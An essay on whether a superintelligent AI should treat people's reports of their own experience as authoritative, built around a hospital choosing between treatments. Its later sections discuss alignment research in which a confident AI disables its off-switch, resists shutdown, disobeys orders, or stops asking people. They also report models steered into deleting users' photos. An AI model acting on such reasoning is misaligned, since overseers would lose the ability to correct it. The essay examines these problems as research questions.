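# Human reports of experience as an authority for a superintelligent AI

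## What would it mean to treat people as authorities on experience?

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions by how well they score on some objective. Route-planning software, for example, chooses routes that reduce travel time or fuel use. People can also build optimizers whose objective concerns how other beings feel, such as reducing pain on a hospital ward. A superintelligent AI is one that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting and persuading them. It could pursue an objective about feelings across a whole society, and it might do so without feeling anything itself.

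Such a system might lack phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, used much the same definition, and counted both perceiving (sights, sounds) and feeling (pleasure, pain) as experience. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. An objective such as "reduce suffering" is about valence, so a system without experiences would be trying to change something it had never felt.

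One response is that the system should defer to people about what their experiences are like, accepting their judgement in place of its own. There seems to be no single worked-out proposal for this, but parts of one appear in philosophy of mind, the epistemology of testimony (the study of when to believe what others say), research on measuring well-being, pain medicine, law, and alignment theory (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend).

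Treating people as authorities on experience starts with first-person reports, which are people's statements or ratings of their own experience, such as "it burns" or "seven out of ten". Public bodies already use these reports. The US Social Security Administration (2016), in a ruling on disability claims, defines a symptom as the individual's own description of an impairment. A report becomes testimony when the person offers it to someone else as a reason to believe what it says, as when a patient tells a nurse "it burns" rather than writing it in a private diary.

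Suppose a hospital lets a system of this sort choose between two treatments for the same illness. Patients recover faster on the first treatment, and the hospital's measures of distress (heart rate, stress hormones, facial movement) are lower too. Yet patients say the first treatment is harder to bear. The distress readings therefore conflict with the patients' own reports of how they feel. If the instruments measured only recovery, there would be no such conflict, and the hospital would only have to weigh health against comfort.

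### What the patients would be authorities about

An epistemic authority is someone better placed than oneself to find the truth about something. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to chatbots, notes that some tie this standing to accreditation, while others accept lived experience as a basis for it. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is also about people deferring to machines, but it borrows a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger that applies equally well to machines deferring to people. On that definition, A is an authority for S in a given domain, at a given time and for a given goal, if S rightly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach the goal, and A has this ability because A is in a much better position than S to know.

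If S is the hospital system and A is a patient, S can outperform every oncologist and still be the layperson about what chemotherapy feels like, because authority is relative to a domain. Because of the word "prepared", a patient who knows exactly how bad the treatment is but is afraid to complain is not an authority in this sense.

Experiential authority is the standing of a person's report to settle, or help settle, what their experience is like. It covers only some of what patients say, because they talk about several different things, often at once.

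| What the patient is speaking about | What the patient might say |
|---|---|
| What the experience is like | "It's a deep ache, and worse than the other treatment." |
| What caused it | "It's the new drug that does this to me." |
| Whether it is good for them | "I'm better off for having gone through it." |
| What they would choose | "I wouldn't do it again." |

Only the top row is at issue. People are often poor judges of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes the best-known evidence, published by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. In one of their studies, people explained their preference for a product by its quality, although the products were identical and the preference apparently came from the product's position. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious sources of decisions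 and leave open how well people know their current states. So if a patient blames a new drug for nausea that began before the first dose, the patient is wrong about the cause, but that is no reason to doubt the report of nausea.

Whether a treatment is good for someone depends not only on how it feels now but also on how long they will live, their plans and obligations, and how they will feel later. The treatment's overall value and how it feels are closest on a view like that of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), which identifies happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain. Even on that view, a patient who judges a treatment good overall is predicting experiences they have not had yet.

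People's choices are imperfect evidence about their experience. Mill thought that the only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have felt both, and to go with the majority if they disagree. This test is hard to apply in the hospital, since many patients will have had one treatment and can only imagine the other. The system should give the most weight to the few who have had both. But Mill also inferred people's verdicts from their preferences, while granting that they often choose a nearer good they know to be the lesser one. A patient who judges correctly how two treatments feel may also choose the one that feels worse, in order to attend a daughter's wedding in the spring.

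### How much authority

A person's report of their experience might count as one piece of evidence, as a default that only strong reasons can displace, as a veto, or as the final word. Existing practice has examples of each.

US disability law treats people's reports of their symptoms as one kind of evidence among others. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we evaluate symptoms, including pain*, a claimant's statements alone cannot establish a disability. Medical signs or laboratory findings must first show an impairment that could reasonably produce the pain. Officials then weigh what the claimant says about its intensity alongside daily activities, medication and past treatment, and they may not reject those statements solely because the objective evidence doesn't support them. A hospital system that followed this model would weigh the patients' complaints alongside their stress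 hormone levels and could overrule the complaints.

*Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* (Kious, Lewis and Kim, 2023) describes a stronger rule for psychiatrists, who must regard patients as trustworthy except in special circumstances. The phrase "presumption of truth", from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, fits this rule, because anyone who wants to set a patient's report aside has to show why.

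What would be a strong enough reason? Lange gives four grounds for suspending deference to a machine, and most of them carry over to patients:

- The authority is speaking outside its proper domain, as when a patient explains the chemistry of nausea.
- It has shown systematic bias or recurring errors. Think of a patient who circles the same number every morning, whatever happened overnight.
- There is evidence it plausibly did not consider. Perhaps the patient was rating yesterday's dose by mistake. (Patients do not consult their own hormone readings either, but they hardly need them to know that something hurts.)
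- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.

The last is unusual because nobody else has the patient's pain. Unless there is somehow reason to give the monitors equal authority, their disagreement with the patients is not enough to override the default of trusting the patients' reports. The system would have to find something wrong with the reports.

A veto differs in that it limits what the system does but not what it believes. *The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the postwar trials of Nazi doctors, lets the subject of an experiment end it if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Nobody has to verify that it is impossible. The scientist must also be prepared to stop if there is probable cause to think that injury, disability or death is likely. Either side can therefore halt the experiment, and neither can force it to continue. Under such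 a veto, the hospital system would have to stop the first treatment at a patient's request even if it was certain the patient was exaggerating. But the veto would not show that the second treatment feels better, and if a patient vetoed both, the system would have nothing left to offer.

In 1968 the nurse Margo McCaffery defined pain in a way that gives the person experiencing it complete authority. Pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is" (quoted in a tribute to McCaffery in ONS Voice, the magazine of the Oncology Nursing Society). Djordjevic (2023), in *Pain cannot (just) be whatever the person says*, notes that McCaffery was responding to the persistent undertreatment of pain, that undertreatment continues despite the definition, and that the definition leaves out aspects of pain that matter for treating it. The definition makes good sense as a rule of conduct for nurses who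 are inclined to disbelieve people, but taken literally as an account of what pain is, it means that no one's report of their own pain can be wrong.

Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, argues against two subtler ways philosophers have tried to give people the final word. Daniel Dennett granted people "dictatorial authority" over the account of how things seem to them. Schwitzgebel replies that a courtroom witness has the same authority over their own testimony, but that this doesn't establish what happened. The hospital could give patients complete control over what goes into their records and still not know what the first treatment was like.

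The other attempt, which goes back to Richard Rorty, is to say that people may be wrong about their experience but that no accepted procedure could ever make it rational for others to think so. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of an island that only one person has visited. The visitor is the best authority on its flowers. But if botanists know very similar flowers from neighbouring islands, and can explain how an amateur would misperceive one detail, they may reasonably correct the visitor on that detail, even over strenuous objection. Schwitzgebel seems right. Introspection, the way a person forms judgements about their own present mental states, has limits, and few if any philosophers now think people are infallible about all their mental states. It is hard to defend the claim that people have the final word on what is true of their experience. Whether they should have the final say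 over what the system does to them is a separate question, which an error in their reports would not settle.

### When a report is evidence at all

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets out two conditions, both with a long history in philosophy, that a report of a feeling must meet to count as evidence of the feeling. Under the Reference Condition, the "I" in the report must refer to whoever is producing it. Under the Causation Condition, the feeling must be part of what causes the report. Šekrst gives the example of someone saying that it is raining. Their statement is a reason to believe it because the weather is part of why they spoke, whereas a tape recording of the same sentence is no evidence about today's weather.

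The natural test is whether the person would have answered the same question differently had their state been different. A report has state dependence if it passes this test and is produced by the state it describes. It need not be accurate. A patient who rates every pain two points too high still passes, but one who ticks "tolerable" on every form without reading it fails, even on days when the pain is tolerable.

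Šekrst devised the test for chatbots, and they fail it. A small version of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published each stage of its training, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 trials when asked plainly. When instructed to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. The stock phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in a corpus close to the model's original training text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the hand-picked dialogues later used to train it as an assistant. Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better as evidence than the affirmations. The result doesn't rule out an inner state that contributes to the model's output, but nobody has shown that there is one.

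People also learn their words for feelings from others, so that alone cannot disqualify a report. In Šekrst's view, human reports are credible because there is independent evidence that they depend on mental states. The reports vary in an orderly way with the intensity of a stimulus, and after brain damage they diverge from a person's mental states in recognisable ways. People in pain also do not usually agree when told they are not in pain.

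Šekrst states the Causation Condition for the particular report, but defends human reports by arguing that the faculty behind them depends, in general, on the person's states. A particular report can fail the condition even when the faculty works. Patients in the hospital may be perfectly capable of feeling and describing pain, and still say "fine" because the nurse looks exhausted or because a persuasive system has coached them. In a case that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses for another purpose, Kate believes that she distrusts her mother because her therapist told her so, when in fact she trusts her. Kate's faculties may be working, but this report comes from what her therapist said. A system meant to defer to people needs the stricter reading, which applies the condition to each report.

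State dependence is also not enough for authority, since a thermometer has it. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between a mere source of information and an informant. We only need to check that a thermometer is well calibrated, whereas an informant is someone we should question, challenge, and hear out when they take something back. The hospital system could read patients' ratings as it reads their heart rates. If it treated patients as authorities, it would also have to let them answer that the form has the wrong questions, and that the problem with the first treatment is dread more than pain.

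Petruzella's paper is about whether to believe AI systems that talk of inner states, but one of its arguments also applies to people. Anyone can check a claim about the Battle of Hastings against the records, but there are no such records for "I'm in pain." People accept that claim from one another because they take the speaker to have special access to their own mind. This is compatible with Šekrst's evidence. Experiments can establish that pain reports depend on something in the person and change with the stimulus, but not that the feeling is as the person describes it.

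Instruments also depend on people's reports. A brain scan can identify pain only because researchers first matched scans with what people said they were feeling, as the encyclopedia entry notes in discussing the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Similarly, the hospital's monitors count a racing heart and high stress hormones as signs of distress because earlier patients with such readings said they were distressed. When the system weighs its monitor readings against the reports of patients who find the first treatment harder to bear, it is largely weighing earlier patients' reports against theirs.

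## What do people know about experience that a machine might lack, and can they pass it on?

Suppose the hospital system had every brain scan, hormone reading and complaint from its patients, and could explain how each came about. Many philosophers think it could still be missing something that any patient knows. If they are right, patients have an advantage over the system that more data will not remove. But patients may find this knowledge hard to share, since they can only give the system more words and numbers.

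### The bat and the colour scientist

Thomas Nagel made this argument in 1974 using bats, which find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any human one. If bats are conscious, there is something it is like to perceive the world that way. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in their mouth, but as Nagel pointed out, they learn from this only what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat.

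Studying the bat's brain may not help either. Science usually progresses by relying less on any one point of view. For example, creatures with very different senses could all come to understand lightning as an electrical discharge. But experience is "essentially connected with a single point of view", as Nagel puts it in a phrase that Faulkner takes up in *Communicating your point of view* (2021). A description that anyone could understand from any point of view therefore seems likely to leave out what the experience is like for the bat.

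Frank Jackson's argument, from 1982, is about a person. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical truth about colour vision from a black-and-white monitor. One day she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. The argument goes roughly like this, following Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*:

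1. Before she left the room, Mary knew all the physical truths.
2. There was at least one truth she did not know, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So not all truths are physical truths.

The conclusion contradicts physicalism, the view that all truths are physical. Most physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but deny that it is a new truth.

David Lewis held that when Mary first sees red, she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise that experience. Laurence Nemirow had much the same idea but counted only imagining. People can't learn to ride a bicycle from lectures, but no one concludes from this that cycling involves non-physical facts. Faulkner objects that the ability also produces ordinary knowledge of truths. For example, someone who can remember the taste of Vegemite can report that it tastes yeasty.

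Other physicalists, including David Papineau, say that Mary gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. Someone might know for years that water boils at 100 degrees without knowing that H₂O does, although these are the same fact. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state people are in when they see red. Now that she has been in it, she can also think of it as *this*.

These replies may well save physicalism, but both imply that Mary lacked something while she was in the room. A machine that has never felt anything would lack it too, for every experience and not just for colours. How serious this is depends on which account is right. If Jackson is right, there are truths about chemotherapy that the hospital system could never work out from physical data. If Lewis is right, the system could know all the truths and lack only certain skills, such as imagining nausea, and it might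 not need those skills.

### Would the machine need what it lacks?

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that lacking first-hand knowledge of experience would be crippling. On this view, "I am in pain" states a first-person fact, as objective a feature of the world as the mass of the electron. Pearce imagines a tribe of brilliant reasoners, all blind from birth, one of whom takes a drug that causes visual experiences. The drug-taker comes back convinced that these experiences matter enormously, but sounds mad to everyone else. The others reason correctly but lack the concepts to understand the claim. Pearce thinks digital computers are in the same position with respect to all experience, including pleasure and pain, and that an agent ignorant of something so basic could not count as superintelligent.

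Pearce bases his view that digital computers cannot feel on a conjecture about quantum effects in the brain, which he admits most AI researchers would dismiss. He also predicts that unfeeling machines would be bad at understanding people because, beyond crude regularities, they would have to calculate what people do from physics, which would take longer than the age of the universe. That prediction has held up poorly, because AI systems have learned to predict much of what people say from records of what people have said. If superintelligence requires understanding every first-person perspective, an unfeeling system isn't superintelligent, but it could still outthink everyone in the hospital.

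Mitchell Porter makes a narrower argument that seems stronger in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*. Porter considers an AI that learns by finding the simplest causal model that could have produced its data. The model might be correct in every detail about how tissue damage causes state X, and how X causes people to pull their hand away, cry out and want it to stop. But it wouldn't include what X is like. Someone would have to tell the AI that X is pain, and Porter adds that even then it would not really know that being in X means feeling pain. Porter worries that the people who tell it might be wrong. An AI's observations can expose a mistaken theory of physics built in by its designers, but it is much less clear what observation would expose a mistaken theory of which states are felt.

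In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks what practical difference this makes to someone who just wants an AI that works and does no harm. Porter answers that an AI will find it hard to be ethical if it doesn't know who is conscious. The reader replies that people manage this with their ordinary senses, and that recognising a person need not differ in kind from recognising a teacup.

To choose between two treatments, the hospital system needs to know which one feels worse, how much worse, and for whom. It doesn't obviously need to know what nausea is like. A completely colour-blind person could run a good paint shop with an instrument that measures light and a record of which colours customers liked together. On this view, a complete model of pain's causes, its effects, and how it compares with other states includes everything anyone needs to act well.

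The philosopher David Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disagree about whether a superintelligent AI could work out for itself that people feel things. Chalmers thinks that even a being who knew the position of every particle would have to be told. Yudkowsky argues that such a being would notice people constantly talking about their experiences, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they talked that way without having any.

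Scott Alexander argues in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* that beings without experiences would still describe them as people do, and that this would be no coincidence. He considers philosophical zombies, which have all the abilities of people but no experiences, and he doesn't assume that they talk about experience. If a zombie were shown a rose and asked how it knows that the rose is red, it couldn't describe the chemistry of its eyes, which it may never have studied. It wouldn't say that its mouth just moved, because zombies, like people, can tell speaking from a spasm. It would have to say that it received some visual information and examined it. It can sketch the rose, so the information is presumably laid out something like a picture. The colours can't arrive as code numbers, because people take in a scene in a tenth of a second, and nobody can decode a large grid of numbers that fast.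 So each point in the picture must simply strike the zombie as red, and it can't explain any further. A zombie that reported this would sound very much like a person describing the redness of red.

If Alexander is right, the system could fully explain every complaint on the ward, and the complaints alone would give it no reason to think that anyone was suffering. (Alexander finds the argument confusing too, and is unsure which theory of consciousness it favours.) Even so, when patients say that the first treatment is harder to bear, that is a reason to think it is, whether or not their reports meet the Causation Condition. The zombie's way of encoding red may be, in people, the experience of red itself, in which case the experience does cause the talk. Or the experience may be something extra that accompanies the encoding and has no effects. The reports would then fail the condition, but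 they would still rise and fall with experience because both depend on the encoding.

So the practical reader is probably right that a model of what pain does would be enough to act on, provided that someone has labelled pain as the state to reduce. The system cannot work that out from the causal model alone. People have to tell it, and they may have to do so more than once, because a new drug can produce feelings that nobody has described before.

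### What patients can pass on

Lewis thought that no lessons, however thorough, could teach someone what a new experience is like: "You can't learn it by being told about the experience." Someone who has never smelled a skunk won't know what it is like until they smell one. Lewis allowed one far-fetched exception, in which future neuroscience or magic puts someone's brain into the right state directly. On his view, the hospital system could read every memoir of illness ever written and be no closer to knowing what nausea is like.

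Yet people write such memoirs, and others read them in order to find out. Karl Marlantes wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might enlist and for politicians who might send them. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, tries to do justice both to Lewis and to Marlantes by distinguishing three standards of knowledge about an experience. Applied to the nausea of chemotherapy, they look like this:

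| Standard | What the knowledge rests on | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Having had the experience | A former patient |
| Silver | Having had a similar experience | A nurse who was once badly seasick |
| Bronze | True information, with no relevant experience behind it | A system that has read every patient's account |

A book can't give its readers gold, but it can help them reach silver by showing them which of their own experiences to draw on and how to adjust them. Cath gives the example of an ambulance officer who has never been to war. By talking to veterans, she might learn that some of what they felt resembles what she has felt when facing injured and violent people. Silver comes in degrees, depending on how similar the two experiences are.

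A listener that has never felt anything has no similar experience to draw on, so it can never get beyond bronze, though it could still know a lot. Cath compares two people who have studied soldiers' feelings but never fought. One has learned only about guilt and shame, while the other has also learned about comradeship and elation, and so knows more about what war is like. By that measure, the hospital system could know far more about nausea than any nurse or any single patient.

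An unfeeling system couldn't judge for itself how bad the nausea is. A disagreement between L. A. Paul and Cath about parenthood helps show why. Paul argues that people cannot rationally decide to have a child on the basis of what it would be like, because they cannot work out the value of that experience until they have had it. Cath replies that different experiences have features in common, so someone who has babysat or looked after younger siblings may be able to make a reasonable estimate. That seems right about people, but it depends on having had a related experience, and an unfeeling system has had none. It can infer that a new drug's nausea will be bad because people who had something similar said *that* was bad, but its information about how bad things feel always comes from someone else.

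Faulkner explains Lewis's pessimism by looking at how testimony normally works. When a physicist tells someone that E = mc², the listener can come to know it without understanding the proof, because the physicist or a colleague could in principle lay out the grounds so that anyone clever enough could see that it is true. When someone says that the cat is on the mat, a little is lost, since hearing "I can see it" doesn't let the listener see the cat. When someone reports an experience, everything that makes the speaker's knowledge special is lost. A patient's grounds for knowing what nausea is like are available only from the patient's own point of view, so the patient can't put them into words that anyone can follow.

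Faulkner thinks the listener can still treat what the patient says as evidence, the way a doctor treats a measles rash, and learn that it is true. Or the listener can believe the patient and then try to imagine things from the patient's point of view. With enough relevant memories, the listener may end up knowing just what the patient knows.

On this account there is no such thing as bronze, because truths learned from evidence, however many, are not knowledge of what an experience is like. In the hospital system's case, this account and Cath's disagree mostly about what to call the knowledge it has. Both imply that the system could know that the first treatment feels worse, but not what either treatment feels like.

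People who describe an experience generally want their listeners to believe them, and Faulkner thinks they object, with reason, to being treated like a rash. An unfeeling system could go some way towards meeting this. It could accept a patient's word that the treatment is unbearable without first checking it against the monitors. It could not go on to imagine the treatment. Suppose a patient says that the nausea is like missing a step on the stairs, over and over, for six hours. A nurse gets something from that at once, from having missed a step. The system can look up what other patients who talked that way said and did next. That might make it better than the nurse at predicting who will stop treatment, but it understands one patient's comparison only through what other people have said. (Whether a system that predicted reports perfectly would still need to ask for them is a separate question.)

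### What language models have picked up

If language models feel nothing, they are the closest thing there is to such a listener. They learn mainly from text, much of it written by people describing what things are like. To test how much they have learned, researchers ask them to rate words and compare their ratings with people's. The best-known collection of human ratings is the Lancaster norms. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), they average the answers of 3,500 people about 39,707 English words. People rated how strongly they experience what each word stands for through six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

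*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four models that are now several generations old. It tested whether each model agreed with an individual person less than people agree with one another. GPT-4 did not fall short on any of seven general qualities, such as how exciting or how good a thing is, but it did on two of the six senses and three of the five kinds of bodily action. The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of action. Training on images as well as text seemed to help GPT-4, which improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 most on the qualities related to vision.

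How closely models match people depends on how researchers ask. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, touch and taste. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement and two groups of people would reach about 0.89. Larger models did better. In another experiment, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, social matters and mere word associations. Here the best correlation was about 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did not reliably do better. The models gave many more word associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and inner states.

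So the models could often rate the emotional side of a word when asked, but they brought it up less than people do. This result comes from nouns, so we can't safely assume that it applies to patients or to a more advanced system. But if it did, the hospital system might estimate patients' dread quite accurately on a form that included a question about dread, yet never add that question itself. Patients who can only fill in the system's forms would have no way to point out that the question was missing.

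Further training on human ratings can close much of the gap. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's sensory and bodily ratings of words, then tested whether words that were similar for people were also similar for the model. On English words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, still raised it to 0.58. Taste improved less than any other sense, perhaps because most words have little to do with taste and their ratings bunch near zero. Training in a question-and-answer format improved the model's ratings much less, so what it learned depended a good deal on how people's judgements were presented to it.

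These studies do not test whether a model knows what anything is like. As Xu and colleagues mention, people born with little or no sight can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. A model that matched human ratings perfectly might be in the same position, or in Mary's. The goodness ratings concern things like flowers and justice, and do not measure how anybody feels at the time. But the studies do suggest that people can use words and numbers to pass on a good deal about which things are alike and which senses they involve, and that ratings researchers collect deliberately can supply information a model did not pick up from ordinary text.

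### If the machine can feel

If the AI is conscious, it may not be limited to bronze. It could use its own experiences to understand a patient's, as the nurse uses seasickness. How well this worked would depend on how similar the experiences were, which raises Nagel's problem with the bat again. A conscious machine with no stomach might understand nausea about as well as people understand what sonar is like for a bat. It might even do worse than a machine that felt nothing, if it wrongly assumed its own bad states were like the patient's and trusted them over what the patient said.

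*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) examined 25 language models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other things. Strengthening this pattern in some of the models led them to choose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. The paper leaves open whether any of this involves feeling. A model would need some representation of pain just to predict what people write about it.

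They also found that the pattern responded to harm aimed at the model, but not to suffering that a user described. If that result holds, models would not seem to be using the pattern to understand anyone else's pain, even if it were a feeling. But the result may not hold, because *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested some of the same models and found support for it at some stages of their processing and evidence against it at later ones.

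Ferrara mainly asked whether models can report the pattern when researchers switch it on. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier could detect the pattern inside it almost perfectly. Smaller models reported it without error, but only after being trained to do so. A model's failure to report pain is therefore poor evidence that it has no pain-like state, and a trained report would show only that the state is there, not whether the model feels it. If the hospital system told a patient that it knew how the nausea felt, nobody could yet check whether it was drawing on its own experiences or on what earlier patients had written.

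## How much weight should a report get from a system that predicts people well?

Suppose a patient rates their nausea at 7 out of 10, but the hospital's system estimates it at 4, based on its monitors and data from thousands of earlier patients. If the goal is the most accurate estimate, how far should the system move its estimate towards 7?

In the simplest case, there is a true level of nausea, everyone uses the scale in the same way, and both figures are right on average. Their errors are also independent, so when the system guesses too low, the patient is no more likely than usual to do the same. Let s be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the system's errors, and t the typical size of the patient's. Their squares, s² and t², are the variances. If the report gets a weight of w and the system's own estimate gets the remaining 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

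w²t² + (1 − w)²s²

This is smallest when its slope, 2wt² − 2(1 − w)s², is zero, which gives

w = s² / (s² + t²)

If the patient is typically off by 1 point and the system by 2, the report gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the best estimate is 6.4. In the table below, the patient stays as accurate as before while the system improves.

| System's typical error | Weight on the report | Best estimate | Typical error of best estimate |
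|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.196 |

In the last row, the system can almost ignore the patient's report, even though the patient is as reliable as before. Asking the patient also helps little, because the report lowers the system's typical error only from 0.2 to 0.196. So if the only reason to defer to people is that their reports are good evidence, that reason weakens as the system improves.

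### Deference that depends on ignorance

Alignment researchers faced the same problem when they asked whether an AI would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is good for its owner but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action that might help or harm the owner. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off.

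Suppose the hospital system estimates that a change of treatment has a 60% chance of making a patient 10 units better off and a 40% chance of making them 10 units worse off. Going ahead without asking the patient is worth 2 units on average. If the patient reliably allows good changes and blocks bad ones, asking first is worth 6, so the system should ask. Now suppose the estimated chance that the change is good is 99%. Going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. But if the patient makes the wrong choice one time in twenty, asking is worth only 9.4, and the system does better by going ahead.

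Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait for its owner's decision is σ² times a measure of how strongly the owner's choice responds to the action's real value, minus the size of μ times the chance that the owner overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and only the loss from being overridden remains. Sometimes a robot should not wait for a person's decision. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

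The paper also mentions a limitation of the game, which is that the robot can learn what is good for the owner only from the owner's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. The hospital system has other sources, including the ward's monitors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people reason imperfectly, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

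*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. If the person is not perfectly rational, a robot with an accurate model of them does better by acting on what it infers they want than by always obeying. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when that order was the best available.

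The robot disobeyed more than it should have when its model left out something the person cared about, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. The hospital system would have the same problem if its forms left out dread. It might attribute a patient's refusal of the first treatment to confusion. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period while checking whether its model can explain the orders. If many orders look wrong whatever the person might want, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go back to obeying.

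The philosopher Joseph Raz, writing mainly about governments, proposed an account of authority with much the same consequence. On his "normal justification thesis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains it, someone has authority over a person who would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by working things out alone. The directives then replace that person's judgement instead of being weighed against it. Raz thought expert advice works similarly. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes him as holding that people benefit from such advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

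In the first row of the table, the patient would be the authority on their nausea. But taking the patient's word outright would leave a typical error of 1, while giving it a weight of 0.8 lowers the error to 0.89. (McMyler doubts, on other grounds, that anything can replace a person's reasons for belief the way an order replaces reasons for action.) The last row is a more serious problem, because if authority goes to whoever tracks the reasons better, the patient there should defer to the system about how sick they feel.

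In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also compare insiders with outsiders, counting a process as introspection if it gives an AI information about its own internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of compute or less. They wanted to exclude cases such as someone waking up, reading the thermometer that an experimenter used on them while they slept, and correctly reporting a fever.

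The definition is meant for AI, and it gives an odd result when applied to people. A patient notices nausea with almost no effort, so this would still count as introspection if a system needed a brain scan and a data centre to detect it more accurately. It would no longer count if a system could do so just as easily, even though nothing about the patient had changed. Until such a system exists, the hospital has a good reason to ask patients how they feel, because asking is easy. But if a system has already made a more accurate estimate, the ease of asking is no reason to believe the patient's answer instead.

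### The redundancy objection

So far, the patient's report has given the system new information, even if it wasn't very useful. But a superintelligent system might already know what the patient will say. The redundancy objection is that a system that can predict every report doesn't need to ask for one.

This objection holds even if people are reliable. If patients are never wrong about their nausea and the system predicts every report correctly, then its predictions are never wrong about the nausea either. It might also predict that a patient would rate the nausea 7, change the rating to 6 on reflection, and then complain that the form has no question about dread. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the same point about behaviour, that an agent that can already predict everything a person does cannot learn anything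 more by watching them.

Asking can also wake a patient or remind them of nausea they had forgotten. The system could instead predict what the patient would say and act on that. This would seem to provide all the benefits of deference without bothering the patient.

Alignment theorists have argued for years about a closely related problem called fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Russell's group wants to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. The worry is that such a machine would do better to study people until it has learned all it can and then act on its own conclusions. If it expects to do this later, it has a reason to resist being switched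 off now.

Defenders reply that a machine that has really learned what people want does no harm by ignoring their mistakes. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the machine having learned this correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that a machine that starts with the wrong assumptions about what people might want may never learn the truth, and that departing from human advice can then make things worse.

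### Errors that predictions inherit

To find that the system's typical error was 0.2, engineers would have to compare its estimates with what patients say, because they cannot compare them with the nausea itself. Perez and Long's *Towards Evaluating AI Systems* (2023) describes self-reports as the main way of assessing such states in people, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) calls them a primary source of evidence about subjective experience.

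Suppose everyone on the ward rates their nausea 2 points too low because they learned as children not to make a fuss. A system trained on their ratings will also give estimates that are 2 points too low. Its estimates will match the ratings as well as if both were correct, so the engineers will report a typical error of 0.2 when the real one is about 2.

This is a good reason to distrust the last row of the table, but not to give the patient's report more weight. The report is also 2 points too low and has the patient's own random error as well, so the system's figure is still closer. Averaging the two figures, however they are weighted, won't remove a bias they share.

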